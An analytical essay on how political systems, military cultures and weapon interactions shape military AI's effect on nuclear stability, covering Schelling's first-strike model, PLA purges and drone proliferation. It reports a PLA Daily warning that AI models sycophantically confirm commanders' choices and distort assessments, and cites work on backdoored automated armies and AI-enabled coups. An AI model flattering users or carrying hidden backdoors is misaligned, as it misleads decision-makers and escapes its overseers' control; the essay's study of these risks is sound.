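# How political systems, military organisational cultures and interactions between weapons shape the strategic effects of military AI

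## Strategic stability and the conditions that change AI's effect on it

Strategic stability is a situation in which rival states feel no pressure to strike first or to escalate, so that war happens only if someone deliberately chooses it. American strategists developed the idea in the late 1950s for the nuclear rivalry with the Soviet Union, and analysts still use it to judge whether a new weapon makes nuclear war more or less likely. In recent years they have applied it to AI.

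Armed forces now use AI to pick out possible targets in drone and satellite images and to help guide drones. They also use it in decision-support systems, software that sorts information or recommends actions while a person formally decides. The use of modern AI in nuclear early warning, the detection of incoming missiles, is still largely at the research stage, although simpler automation has run parts of the nuclear infrastructure since the 1960s. China, France, the United Kingdom and the United States have stated that they will not bring AI into key decisions about nuclear weapons.

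Careful authors start from these same uses and reach opposite predictions. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (2025), a policy note from the Dutch research centre HCSS, James Johnson warns that AI shortens the time leaders have to deliberate and may misread routine actions as hostile. In *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Trinkunas and Lin (2026) fear that AI could help an attacker find even well-hidden nuclear forces, but they also expect that it could help leaders tell signals from noise in a crisis. Horowitz (2026), a political scientist who worked on emerging military technology at the Pentagon from 2022 to 2024, gives the fullest account of both cases in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*. He concludes that each side may be right at different times, and that almost no evidence exists to decide between them because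 militaries have barely begun to integrate AI into nuclear systems.

Much of the disagreement comes from differing assumptions about the people and states that will use the software. To see why, one has to know what creates the pressure to strike first.

### Why a state might strike first

Where surprise carries an advantage, the fear of an attack becomes a reason to attack. The economist Thomas Schelling illustrated this in *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980; first published 1960) with a man who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would be content for the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to. Schelling treated surprise attack between nuclear powers as the same problem.

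He then turned the scene into a small game between two states. Each receives 1 if neither attacks and 0 if both attack at once. A state that attacks an unprepared rival receives *h*, a number below 1, and the rival receives −*h*. Both therefore like peace better than even a successful surprise. But there is some probability *P* that a state attacks although it should not, through irrationality or through a mistake that sends off its forces. Holding back remains the better choice for both only while

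*P* < 1 − *h*

With *h* at 0.5 and *P* at 0.2 on each side, holding back is worth 0.64 to each state and attacking is worth 0.4, so neither chooses to attack. With *P* at 0.8, holding back is worth 0.04 and attacking is worth 0.1, so both attack. Schelling also considered a surprise attack that succeeds only with probability *Q*. If *Q* is the same for both sides, the condition for holding back becomes *P* < 1 − *Qh*.

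AI can affect two terms in this inequality. A warning system increases *P* if it raises false alarms and lowers *P* if it catches them. Sensors and software that locate a rival's missiles increase *Q*. In Schelling's result, neither state chooses to attack below the limit, however much each worries about the other's suspicions, and both choose to attack above it. Identical AI could therefore have very different effects on two pairs of rivals if one pair started far below the limit and the other close to it. The model simplifies by assuming that both sides know *P*, which no real government does.

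Schelling found a more gradual spiral when he gave each side an imperfect warning system. Such a system can miss an attacking plane or mistake a seagull for one, and at a given level of spending, making one error rarer makes the other more common. A state that grows more afraid of attack will accept more false alarms to miss fewer real attacks. Its rival then faces a greater danger of a mistaken attack and has reason to make the same adjustment. Depending on the model's parameters, these adjustments either level off or keep escalating.

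Second-strike capability, the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate, keeps *Q* low. In *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, Wohlstetter (1958) argued against the common belief that any two nuclear powers deter each other automatically. A journalist had written that only a madman with ten thousand missiles would attack a country that had ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers. Wohlstetter replied that even if those bombers were at ten separate sites, in shelters able to withstand anything short of being in the bomb crater, the chance of any one surviving would be about one in a million.

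In his account, a retaliatory force must do six things: operate in peacetime at bearable cost and without dangerous accidents or false alarms, survive the attack, receive a decision to retaliate, reach enemy territory, get through the defences, and destroy its targets despite shelters. Failure at any one of these makes the force ineffective. Current worries about AI mainly concern the first three.

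Schelling therefore held that the balance is stable only when "neither, in striking first, can destroy the other's ability ...". An attack on those retaliatory forces, rather than on cities, is called a counterforce attack. Schelling used an example to show how much its success depends on the size of the target's arsenal. Suppose a state needs 100 surviving missiles to deter, and each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying one on the ground. To defeat that deterrent, an attacker must fire about 200 missiles at a state with 200, about 800 at a state with 400, and about 2,400 at a state with 800. If attackers get better at finding missiles, a small arsenal might therefore be endangered while a large one stays safe.

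Not everyone accepts that instability of this sort causes wars. Gavin (2026), in *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, notes that specialists have never agreed on a definition of strategic stability, and he disputes the history behind the idea. Schelling's generation had in mind the attack on Pearl Harbor and the mobilisations of July 1914, which they saw as cases where military technology and timetables overrode political decisions. Most historians now explain both wars by deliberate political choices. Gavin also argues that détente between the superpowers began while the United States held a large nuclear advantage, and collapsed after the arms treaties of the 1970s had supposedly secured stability.

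This is a serious objection to any account in which AI by itself causes a war. It is weaker against the claim that AI can make an existing political crisis more dangerous, because there is no sample of nuclear wars that could rule it out. The objection does imply that the political dispute between two rivals is one of the conditions that determine how much the military technology matters.

### Deliberate, inadvertent and accidental escalation

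Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer, writing for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI (2025), define nuclear escalation as a conventional conflict growing past a threshold that one of the parties regards as critical and ending in the use of nuclear weapons. Escalation is deliberate when a state intends it, for example, when a government losing a conventional war decides to use a nuclear weapon.

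Inadvertent escalation occurs when an actor deliberately does something without foreseeing its effect on the opponent. In the typical case Trinkunas and Lin describe, a state attacks a satellite or communications network to win a conventional battle. Because many of these systems serve both conventional and nuclear forces, the opponent may conclude that an attack on its nuclear forces has begun.

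Accidental escalation comes from a mistake or an unauthorised act. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a bear set off an intruder alarm at a base near Duluth, Minnesota. The alert spread to an airfield in Wisconsin, where the wrong alarm sounded, signalling that war had begun. An officer there recognised the mistake before nuclear-armed interceptors took off.

The difference matters for AI because a remedy for one kind of escalation can leave the risk of another unchanged. More reliable software lowers the risk of accidents but does little about inadvertent escalation, which can happen even when every system works as its operators intend. For example, software that tracks a rival's missile launchers perfectly might frighten that rival more than software that often loses them.

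### The same uses, argued both ways

Horowitz groups the pessimistic arguments around false warning, the tracking of nuclear forces, nuclear-armed uncrewed vehicles, and the speed of conventional war. For each, he also gives reasons to expect less harm or even some benefit.

Pessimists worry that AI could cause false warnings of nuclear attack. There is no large record of real attacks, so developers would have to train a missile-detection system on simulations, and it could make unpredictable errors in situations the simulations did not cover. An adversary might also hack the system or feed it false signals. A military that trusted the system fully might cut the number of watch officers and lose the kind of human doubt that led a Soviet officer to dismiss a false alarm in 1983.

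Skeptics doubt that any military would hand over so much to AI, because armed forces want weapons that work and test them at length, and leaders dislike arrangements that limit their choices over nuclear use. The US government promised in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review to keep a human "in the loop" for every action critical to a presidential decision on nuclear use. Faster detection could even help when software works alongside people, because each minute saved in recognising a launch gives leaders another minute to think.

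AI's effect on stability depends on how a state uses the system. Horowitz acknowledges that a military that seriously feared decapitation, a first strike that kills or cuts off the leadership, would, in theory, be more likely to fully automate its warning system. Two states could also install the same detector but strike a different balance between Schelling's two errors, missed attacks and false alarms. The state that feared a disarming attack would choose the setting that misses fewer launches but mistakes more seagulls for planes.

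Drones could watch mobile missile launchers, which survive by moving and hiding, while sensors in narrow seas could follow missile submarines. AI could combine the reports quickly enough to direct a strike. A state that expected this could feel compelled to use its weapons before it lost them. But the attacker would have to find nearly all the launchers at once and hit them before they moved, and undersea vehicles have little power and poor communications.

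When a state hunts an adversary's launchers, the software itself matters more than elsewhere, as do batteries, radios and the speed of missiles. Horowitz grants that unexpectedly fast progress in these fields would strengthen the pessimists' case. Even so, success would depend on the number of launchers, the terrain and the other weapons available. The danger to stability would depend on what the hunted state believed its adversary could do, which may differ from what the adversary can actually do.

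Uncrewed vehicles with nuclear weapons would have nobody on board to notice if something went wrong. But a state with few nuclear weapons might gain from an uncrewed submarine that could stay at sea for years or an uncrewed bomber that could stay airborne for weeks, since more of its force would survive a first strike. In 2018 Vladimir Putin spoke of an uncrewed underwater vehicle with a nuclear warhead, now called Poseidon. In 2016 the American general in charge of nuclear bombers had said that he wanted a crew aboard the new B-21, above all for its nuclear mission. Both countries could build such vehicles, but they differed in how much they valued having a person at the controls, and perhaps in how much they expected to need nuclear weapons early in a war.

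If AI makes conventional war much faster, a government may fear that it will lose before it can reach a considered decision about nuclear weapons. It might then adopt launch on warning, a policy of firing when an attack is reported but before it lands, or pre-delegation, which gives commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons in stated circumstances. The counterargument is that nuclear war plans have always allowed for sudden conventional defeat, so greater speed adds less than it seems to. Horowitz argues that this counterargument is weaker where conventional and nuclear forces share command networks, because a purely conventional campaign could then put the nuclear system at risk. States settled how to arrange these networks long before AI arrived.

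A disagreement about organisations underlies all four pairs. Normal accident theory holds that accidents are unavoidable in systems with complex, tightly linked parts. People who accept this theory and think luck prevented accidental nuclear war will regard any added software as a danger, while those who credit planning and training will think the danger manageable. Horowitz leaves the question open.

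He does not dismiss the technology, and its effect is not linear. Accidents become rarer if AI improves quickly, while cautious militaries don't use it if it improves slowly. The worst case lies between, when a military is enthusiastic enough to field a system that is still unreliable. The start and end of this dangerous period depend partly on how much users trust the system compared with how well it works, and a well-trained force may pass through it sooner.

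### From invention to stability

The arguments are easier to compare along a single causal chain. A laboratory or firm invents a capability, and a military adopts it by paying for it and changing its units, training and plans. Crews and commanders then use it. A rival observes or imagines what the capability can do and responds, and the response raises or lowers the pressure to strike first.

Each of these events is a step on the causal path, and if one does not happen, AI's effect stops there. A drone-tracking system that no military service buys cannot alarm anyone, unless a rival wrongly believes that a service has bought it. A condition, by contrast, changes how strongly one step leads to the next, or in which direction, and it need not come from the AI. Statisticians call such a condition a moderator and a step on the path a mediator, but writers on security often call either one a "mediating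 factor". From here on, a mediating factor always means a condition that changes the size or direction of AI's effect on stability.

| Step | What happens | Conditions that alter it |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | A laboratory, firm or armed service produces a capability | Technical progress; the state's access to firms and skilled people |
| Adoption | A military pays for the system and reorganises to use it | Regime type; service culture; adoption capacity; confidence in retaliation |
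| Use | Crews and commanders follow the system's output or override it | Service culture and training; regime type, through the authority a ruler leaves to subordinates |
| Rival's perception | The rival judges the threat and changes its forces or plans | The other weapons that AI works with; shared networks; the rival's confidence in retaliation |
| Stability | Pressure to strike first or escalate rises or falls | Warning time; the political dispute between the rivals |

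Regime type is the kind of political system a state has, chiefly how democratic or autocratic it is. It matters from an early stage because rulers who distrust their own soldiers may value machines for reasons unrelated to the enemy. Service culture is the set of beliefs an army, navy or air force shares about its purpose and how it should fight. It affects what the service buys and then how its crews treat the machine. Adoption capacity is a military's ability to find the money and make the organisational changes needed to field an innovation. In *Strategic Implications of Deploying Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, Black (2026) likewise expects AI's effect on the balance of power to depend on social, organisational, cultural, doctrinal and technical factors acting together, which suggests that any one of them will be hard to measure alone.

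How rivals perceive each other's military AI deserves as much attention as the systems themselves. Software is difficult to count from a satellite. *AI and International Stability* (2021), a report from the Washington research centre CNAS, argues that military power built on software may be harder for outsiders to judge, which would make miscalculation more likely. It adds that AI used for intelligence could make military power easier to judge, and so defuse some conflicts before they start. Which effect is stronger will vary between pairs of rivals, depending on the quality of each side's intelligence and its leaders' willingness to hear bad news. *The (Elusive) Search for Strategic Stability* (Greitens, 2026) summarises a related concern that authoritarian leaders and systems may be less likely to gather the feedback that a new technology demands. There are now nine nuclear powers, so predictions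 based on the two Cold War superpowers may not apply to the others.

The condition Horowitz emphasises most is a state's confidence that it could retaliate. The more confident a state is, he predicts, the less it will gamble on AI that offers speed or endurance but is less reliable. He cites senior American officials' lack of enthusiasm for AI in core nuclear tasks, Russian interest in uncrewed nuclear bombers and submarines, and the likelihood that North Korea or Pakistan would find automation more tempting. These are illustrations, and Horowitz calls the matter an empirical question for the years ahead. Russia does not fit the simplest version of the prediction well, since it has one of the two largest nuclear arsenals yet is interested in these systems. Horowitz explains this with a further condition, that Russia sees itself as weaker than the United States in conventional war and may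 therefore rely on its nuclear weapons earlier.

A state's confidence that it can retaliate also changes as states react to each other. Suppose one state fields AI that seems able to follow its rival's mobile launchers. The rival's confidence drops, and it automates part of its warning system or gives launch authority to commanders in the field. The first state now faces a greater risk of a mistaken launch and has a stronger reason to track those launchers closely. The rival's confidence, at first a condition for its own choice, has become a result of the first state's choice. Working out which caused which therefore depends heavily on the order of events.

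## Authoritarian rule: loyalty, information and central command

Many autocrats fear their own armed forces as well as foreign enemies, because the armed forces are better placed than anyone else to remove them. This fear can change what they want from military AI. It may make them eager to replace unreliable soldiers with machines, and it may lead them to keep every important decision at the top. Their suspicion may also frighten subordinates into sending up false reports, which then become data for the rulers' software.

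These arguments are mostly theoretical and mostly about China. The cross-country statistical evidence concerns armed drones, most of which people still fly by remote control.

### Replacing soldiers whom the ruler distrusts

Coup-proofing means organising the armed forces so that they are less likely to overthrow the ruler, which often makes them worse at fighting. A ruler may promote officers for loyalty instead of skill, or split the forces into rival bodies that keep each other in check. Scholars call the second method counterbalancing. It is risky because the military may retaliate, and *Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups* (2025) starts from the question of how dictators manage it despite that risk.

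Machines can also protect a ruler from his own soldiers. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Who'll want artificially intelligent weapons?* (2016), Horowitz warned that a focus on wealthy democracies could hide trends elsewhere. He explains why autocrats might want such weapons in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*. A government that deploys a fighter squadron today must put pilots in armed aircraft, and those pilots could in theory attack the regime. If the aircraft fly by remote control or under AI, a few loyalists can operate a larger force from command posts that the regime controls. The ruler then depends less on soldiers outside the most loyal groups and has less need to balance rival forces against one another. Other things being equal, autonomy appeals more to rulers who distrust their soldiers more.

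Roff made a related argument about repression in *autonomous weapons and incentives for oppression* (2016), a post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva. Scholars of political survival hold that a leader stays in power by rewarding a "winning coalition", the people whose support he needs. Those who carry out repression for him expect money and status in return. A leader who could automate surveillance and violence would no longer have to reward them. A reader replied that even partial automation would help the leader. Remotely operated riot-control robots would need fewer people, digital records would let superiors check each operator, and a few armed loyalists could manage all the operators at a small number of sites.

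Roff describes a ruler who worries about the population and the cost of policing it, while Horowitz describes one who worries about his officers. The first fear leads to buying riot-control robots and face recognition, which hardly affect a nuclear rival, and the second to buying uncrewed bombers and submarines, which do.

Horowitz noted in the *Texas National Security Review* in 2018 that democracies also want military AI, to reduce the burden of war on the population and the risk to soldiers. Regime type may therefore affect why a state adopts AI, and what it uses it for, more than how much it adopts.

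The loyalty argument is weakest in assuming that machines are loyal. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) rejects this assumption, arguing that autonomous agents have no sense of honour or sacrifice, may break the law or act against the regime, and will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run. That goes too far for simpler systems, since a drone needs no sense of honour to follow a programmed route. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) is more balanced. It argues that a dictator could build an automated army and police force that follow his orders completely, but that foreign enemies, insiders or people at the companies that built the force could take it over through hidden backdoors or cyberattacks. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* adds that whoever commands such machines would no longer need many human supporters to seize power.

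Automation therefore moves the danger from a large officer corps to the few people who write, maintain and command the software. A ruler gains if he can watch those few more closely than he could watch the officers, but he may lose if a foreign firm supplies the code.

The effect on strategic stability is unclear because AI could have opposing effects that no one has measured. Horowitz expects nuclear-armed autocrats to want fewer people between themselves and a launch, partly because a soldier who secretly opposed the regime might disobey the order. He infers that they may accept more risk from AI in their nuclear forces. If so, they would also lose people who might refuse a mistaken order. But a ruler who distrusts his officers also has reason to keep nuclear weapons in a few closely guarded places, where an enemy can attack them more easily. Machines he trusted might let him disperse the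 weapons, which would make him more confident that he could retaliate.

### Keeping decisions at the top

The same distrust gives a ruler a reason to refuse autonomy, because a machine that chooses its own targets makes decisions that he wants to control. Horowitz thinks autocracies may look sceptical of AI at first for this reason and embrace it later, once distrust of their own people outweighs the wish to centralise. As stated, this prediction is hard to disprove because it is consistent with both reluctance and enthusiasm.

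This argument is easier to test if one separates AI that informs the centre from AI that acts far from it. A ruler intent on control is likely to want the first kind early, but to accept the second only when he believes he can dictate how it behaves.

In *Why Xi's Search for Loyalty is Strangling the PLA's Effectiveness* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), Kareem Korayem, an independent researcher on China's People's Liberation Army (PLA), describes the appeal of systems that inform commanders. Under the Chairman Responsibility System, all major military decisions go to Xi Jinping, who leads the Communist Party and chairs its Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. Modern command networks let senior officers see what a junior officer sees, so they are tempted to direct him. The junior officer knows this and refers the decision upwards to avoid political trouble. PLA analysts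 have noticed that central command is vulnerable when communications fail. As Korayem reads them, they want to give higher officers a better picture of the battle instead of delegating more.

Referring decisions upwards takes time, and Korayem uses the example of a missile attack on a ship to show the effect of delay. If the attacker takes 15 minutes from finding the ship to hitting it, a salvo of 7 to 33 missiles might have an 80 percent chance of a hit. If delays extend this to two hours, the ship could be anywhere in a much larger area, and the attacker would need more than 100 missiles for the same chance.

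Some PLA researchers favour the opposite course, mission command, which means giving subordinates the aim and letting them choose how to achieve it. Beauchamp-Mustafaga, Ke and colleagues (2026), summarising their RAND Corporation report *Mission Command with Chinese Characteristics?*, draw on Chinese military writings about the question. PLA writers recognise that new technology and floods of battlefield data will place growing demands on human decision-makers. Delegation would relieve the pressure, but it conflicts with Beijing's strong preference for political control, so the RAND analysts expect the PLA to adopt it unevenly and incompletely. They sketch three possible outcomes:

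| How far the PLA delegates | Effect on command | Risk in a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Fully | Faster decisions that survive attacks on headquarters | Leaders may feel bolder about using force |
| Partly, because mid-level commanders distrust their subordinates | Senior officers bypass intermediate units ("skip-echelon command"); units perform unevenly | Some units exceed their authority, and leaders have less control of the front line |
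| Hardly at all | Slower and poorer decisions | Military performance stays the same or worsens, and the will to fight may weaken |

A partly delegated force looks the most likely to cause a clash that nobody in Beijing wanted. A fully delegated force might be better at fighting and so more willing to start a fight. AI can favour central command by showing everything to the centre, or delegation by helping junior officers decide, so it does not by itself determine which outcome China gets.

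Tight central control reduces the chance that a local commander starts a clash on his own, but it also makes the centre a more rewarding target. Korayem recommends that China's opponents plan to disrupt its command nodes because units will then wait for orders that never arrive. This may be good advice in a conventional campaign, but if nuclear orders pass through the same nodes, following it risks inadvertent escalation. The effect of centralisation on stability therefore depends on how the opponent responds and how the state has arranged its networks.

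### How fear reaches the data

*Elite Fragmentation and Anxiety in the PLA* (Yang, 2026) argues that under a leader who purges often, the safest course for an officer with bad news is to agree with the leader, suppress any professional judgement that contradicts the leader's, and if necessary pass distorted information up the chain of command. Yang recalls the Great Leap Forward, the campaign that led to the deadliest famine in history, and blames it largely on earlier political campaigns that had silenced dissent.

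The distorted reports then become data for military AI. *AI Dependence and Political Blind Spots Undermine Beijing's War Strategy*, a Foreign Policy Research Institute analysis, warns that if the PLA trains its planning tools on censored intelligence, China could enter a war over Taiwan with an inflated idea of its superiority. In *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, the political scientist Jaehwan Lim (2026) argues that the danger is concentrated in decision-support systems that use readiness assessments, logistics data and personnel records, all of which people write. Software for targeting, image recognition or tracking submarines is less exposed to inflated reports because it learns mainly from sensor data.

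Finally, the software gives the leader's assumptions back to him as a calculation. Lim argues that this makes the old problem worse, because mistaken assumptions now seem certain. That depends on whether automation bias makes a leader doubt a computer's forecast less than a general's.

The software may also add its own bias. Liu reports in *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield* that a June 2026 article in *PLA Daily*, the newspaper of the Central Military Commission, called AI sycophancy a "severe threat" to the PLA. Sycophancy is the tendency of AI models to tell users what they want to hear. The article described models that confirm a commander's existing choice, distort assessments to fit it and ignore the alternatives, which makes miscalculation more likely. Accurate data would not remove this bias, because it comes from how developers train models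 on human feedback.

AI may also improve the information a ruler receives, because a ruler who can see his units directly depends less on their commanders' reports. Fuel use, vehicle movements and satellite images can expose a fabricated exercise, and AI makes it easier to compare them with the reports. The technology that encourages micromanagement could therefore also correct some of the false reports that commanders write out of fear. Neither Lim nor Yang measures which effect is stronger.

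A leader who overrates his conventional forces is more likely to start a war that he would have avoided if he had known the truth. Under the usual definition, this does not count as instability because he chooses the war deliberately. With nuclear weapons, false optimism can raise or lower the risk of a first strike. A leader who wrongly believes that his missiles would survive an attack feels less pressure to fire first, while one who wrongly believes that he could destroy his rival's missiles may be tempted to try.

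### China's purges and its interest in AI

China offers the best-documented case of a ruler who distrusts his officers. Korayem counts more than a hundred senior officers caught up in the recent purges. In January 2026 the defence ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, and Liu Zhenli, the chief of its Joint Staff Department, which plans operations. Lim describes them as the last two men at the top of the PLA with substantial operational experience. Zhang Shengmin, a discipline inspector who had never commanded troops in the field, was the only one left of the six members Xi appointed to the commission in 2022.

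By August, newly promoted full generals had taken over key commands, while acting or unconfirmed officers seemed to hold many other senior posts, according to CNA's *What China's new PLA leaders reveal about Xi's unfinished military rebuild* (2026). Ruberry's *Xi purges top generals for 'disloyalty'* (2026) reports that in September the Chinese government said it had removed two top generals over alleged disloyalty and corruption.

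Yang had written in February that the vacancies might last until the next full meeting of the party's Central Committee, which could fill them, and Lim wrote in August that Xi could use such a meeting to reverse the situation quickly. After the meeting in October, still only two of the commission's seven seats were filled, according to Mann (2026) in *China's Military Purge Explained for US Readers*, who also counts 33 expulsions from the party on 29 October. In November, Zhang Shengmin, who had led the purges, joined the Politburo, according to a *New York Times* report cited by Wright (2026) in *China's Military Purges Accelerate*. The seats left empty after the meeting support Lim's view that Xi finds the vacancies acceptable. Lim offers two possible reasons: Xi may accept lower readiness in exchange for reliability, or he may think the commission matters little now that authority runs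 through him and his staff.

The purges may have causes other than distrust. Corruption in the PLA is real, and some analysts believe that Zhang Youxia and Liu clashed with Xi over the pace of modernisation. The Pentagon has said that the purges could improve readiness in the long term even if they harm it now. However, official statements accused Zhang Youxia of trampling on the Chairman Responsibility System, which is a charge of disloyalty.

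It is harder to establish whether this distrust drives China's investment in AI. Lim relies here on a *Foreign Affairs* article of March 2026, in which Sam Bresnick, Emelia Probasco and Cole McFaul examined thousands of PLA procurement requests. They found prototypes for targeting, cyber operations, undersea tracking and decision support, and concluded that China's leaders do not fully trust the chain of command and may look to decision-support systems to compensate for a "weak and inexperienced" officer corps. But procurement requests seldom show why an army wants something, and the PLA, which has not fought a major war since 1979, would have reason to want such tools even if all its generals were loyal.

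The order of events does little to settle the question either. By 2018, *PLA Daily* was already publishing hundreds of articles a year that mentioned AI, well before the losses of 2025 and 2026. But Xi had also purged members of the commission in 2017, so the distrust predates those losses too.

### What 145,000 newspaper articles can show

The PLA's official position is that humans make decisions with AI's help. *China's military warns that AI cannot replace human decision-making on battlefield* (The Star, 2025) reports that a *PLA Daily* article on 31 December 2024 described AI as a tool under human judgement, partly because it lacks self-awareness.

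Lim's collection contains more than 145,000 *PLA Daily* articles from January 2018 to June 2026, of which roughly 57,000 deal with AI, command or party control. To learn how consistently the newspaper takes this line, Lim searched the full texts for Chinese keywords and for phrases that occur near one another. An article counted as affirming the commander's authority if it explicitly gave a human commander the final decision, or responsibility for it. Nobody read and coded the articles by hand, so the counts measure how often certain wording appears, not what each article means.

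Articles that explicitly state human authority rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025, a 3.4-fold increase. Articles that mention AI or related terms rose from 967 to 2,513 over the same period, so the share stating human authority went from about 4.7 to 6.1 percent. Lim also reports that articles linking AI to command roughly tripled, so most of the increase reflects more writing about AI in command. The figures therefore suggest a consistent position repeated more often, and are not evidence that the institution is growing more worried.

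The newspaper's writers defend human command mainly on professional grounds, arguing that only a person can bear responsibility for war. By Lim's count, operational language appears well over 20 times as often as the language of party control. Lim concludes that the idea of substituting AI for weak commanders has almost no support in the military's own discourse, and that Xi is imposing it on an institution that has publicly taken another view.

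That conclusion is open to question. Lim stresses that nothing appears in *PLA Daily* without institutional authorisation, and Xi chairs the commission that owns the newspaper. The statements on human authority may therefore reflect his policy as much as the officers' defence of their profession. They are also compatible with the PLA's purchases of decision-support systems, which leave the formal decision to a person. The phrase "the commander decides" leaves open which commander, so a leader who wanted to make all the important decisions himself could endorse all 153 articles.

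Lim tried several combinations of search terms and found no article that connects pressure on officers to misreport with the quality of the data that military AI will use. About 340 articles link AI to training data or data quality, with 9 in 2018 and 77 in 2025. Other articles discuss falsification, and the phrase for data fabrication appears 6 times in 2025 and 24 times in the first half of 2026. More than a hundred articles discuss both AI and data integrity, but they deal with civilian statistical fraud, enemy manipulation or technical flaws.

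Lim suggests that this silence may mean that nobody has made the connection, or that officers have made it but cannot publish it because they would have to name the leader's own campaign as the cause. Open sources cannot show which explanation is right, but in either case the PLA cannot work on the problem in its own press.

The first step of the information argument has better support, because the leadership has acknowledged it. In disciplinary regulations issued at the end of 2025, the commission warned against "false war-preparedness" and "fabricated training results". There is no direct evidence for the later steps. Outsiders do not know which records the PLA's models use, whether engineers clean those records, or whether Xi pays attention to the output.

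### Russia, and the limits of one case

Russia is the usual comparison for China. Korayem and the Foreign Policy Research Institute both cite Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. In Korayem's account, a cowed military leadership did not challenge unrealistic political expectations. The case supports the claim that fear distorts what an autocrat hears, but it also shows that this can lead to disaster without AI. It therefore leaves open whether AI adds to the damage in China's case.

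Russia is harder to use as evidence for the loyalty argument. Its interest in uncrewed nuclear weapons could reflect a ruler's distrust of crews, but conventional military weakness, the explanation Horowitz prefers, explains it equally well. The Soviet Union complicates the claim about centralisation, since most accounts of its Perimeter system say it would have passed launch authority to local commanders if the leadership stopped responding after an attack. A regime's fear of losing its leaders in a foreign attack can apparently outweigh its wish to keep control at the centre.

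### Who acquired armed drones

In *Droning On*, Fuhrmann and Horowitz (2017) built the first systematic data set on the spread of drones and found that democracies and autocracies were both more likely than mixed regimes to develop armed drone programmes. Demand therefore did not rise steadily from democracy to autocracy, as one would expect if distrust of soldiers were the main reason for seeking drones. They suggest that democracies and autocracies each have their own incentives. Threats such as terrorism and territorial disputes also made states more likely to seek drones, and technological capacity strongly predicted which states obtained the most sophisticated ones.

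Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann (2022), in *Who's prone to drone?*, studied which countries pursued and obtained armed drones from 1994 to 2019. Regime type had no significant effect up to 2010. From 2011, non-democracies became significantly more likely to pursue and obtain them. The study attributes this change to China's entry into the export market. States that sought status were also more likely to pursue armed drones.

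The earlier finding needs some caution, because three owners are too few to reveal much about who acquires armed drones. *China Has Made Drone Warfare Global* (Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann, 2020) reports that only the United States, the United Kingdom and Israel had them before 2011. Eighteen more countries obtained them from 2011 to 2019. Eleven of the 18 bought them from China, and nine of those 11 were non-democracies at the time of their first purchase, according to the full article, reprinted by Majalla. The United States sold them to one country, France. Non-democracies were more than eight times as likely as democracies to acquire armed drones in those years.

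Export rules explain much of the gap. The Missile Technology Control Regime, a voluntary agreement from 1987, discouraged the United States from exporting drones that could carry more than 500 kilograms further than 300 kilometres. China was not a formal member and said that its export models fell just below the limits. Buyers of American drones also had to accept conditions, including a ban on using unlawful force against their own populations, while China required much less of its buyers.

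Supply and demand are therefore hard to separate. A government that wanted drones to use at home had a particular reason to buy Chinese models, and the export boom may have revealed demand that American rules had blocked. *Drone Proliferation in the Twenty-first Century*, a survey of the field, lists domestic control in authoritarian regimes among the significant consequences of the spread of drones.

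Chinese sales may also explain less of the tilt towards non-democracies than they once did. CNAS's *Drone Proliferation Dataset* (2024) counts 69 sales of armed military drones by three suppliers to 40 countries from 2018 to September 2023. Turkey made 65 percent, China 26 percent and the United States 8 percent. If the tilt came from China's place in the market, it should have weakened as Turkey became the largest supplier. Checking this would mean adding each buyer's regime type to the CNAS records.

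This evidence bears only indirectly on AI, because a remotely piloted drone still needs a trustworthy operator, and buying one from abroad is much simpler than reorganising an army around autonomous systems. The drone studies do show that the supply available to a ruler can matter as much as the ruler's preferences. The same should hold for AI if some governments can buy only from suppliers that do little vetting of their customers.

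### Different kinds of autocracy

A ruling party, a single strongman and a group of generals face different dangers from their armies, but most of these arguments treat all autocracies alike. *Leadership Transitions and Survival*, a dissertation, finds that military regimes are especially vulnerable to coups. In theory, that gives generals in power the strongest reason to want loyal machines. But they would need the officers around them to help introduce the machines, and those officers might well refuse because the machines would make them dispensable.

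A ruling party has other ways to control the military. In China, the party shares command with the military through a dual structure, which the RAND analysts say slows decisions, and it has its own discipline inspectors. Such a party may have less need for loyal machines. It may also receive better information, as long as several senior people can compare what they hear. These checks are weak under a strongman, so one would expect both the demand for loyal machines and the distortion of reports to be greatest there. No study has yet compared how the three kinds of regime use military AI.

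Individual states also change. China is still run by a party, but a commission designed for seven members now has two, and Yang describes one man's judgement replacing the collective wisdom of senior officers. A data set that gave China the same label in 2012 and 2026 would not record this change, which matters most to these arguments.

AI could itself cause such a change, in democracies as well as autocracies. Forethought describes a powerful head of state who presses for military AI that puts his commands first, despite legal limits, and later uses it to stage a coup. Whether a democracy could prevent this would depend on the legislators, officers and firms who influence what its armed forces buy.

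## Democratic politics: casualties, public opinion, legislatures and firms

Elected leaders in secure democracies have little need for coup-proofing because their generals are unlikely to overthrow them. But voters can end their careers, and legislators, judges and companies can block their plans. Immanuel Kant thought that needing citizens' consent would make a state cautious about war, because the citizens would have to fight and pay for it. This argument is weaker if machines do much of the fighting.

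### Who pays when machines fight

Caverley (2014), in *Democratic Militarism*, disputes the assumption that voters bear the burden of war. He examines how war affects the median voter, the person in the middle of the income range, through deaths and taxes. A democracy that spends heavily on equipment can go to war by mobilising money instead of people, so few voters or their children are at risk. Economic inequality then shifts much of the tax bill to richer people.

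Suppose a war costs an average of $1,000 per taxpayer, and the government funds it with a tax proportional to income. A median voter who earns 60 percent of the average income pays $600. In a more unequal country, where she earns 40 percent of the average, she pays $400 for the same war. If she thinks the aim is worth $500, she opposes the war in the first country and supports it in the second.

Economists call this moral hazard, meaning that people take more risks when someone else bears the loss. Caverley concludes that the average voter may be as willing as a despot, or even more willing, to choose an aggressive strategy when others bear the burden. A war that places little burden on that voter may still place a very heavy one on the country as a whole.

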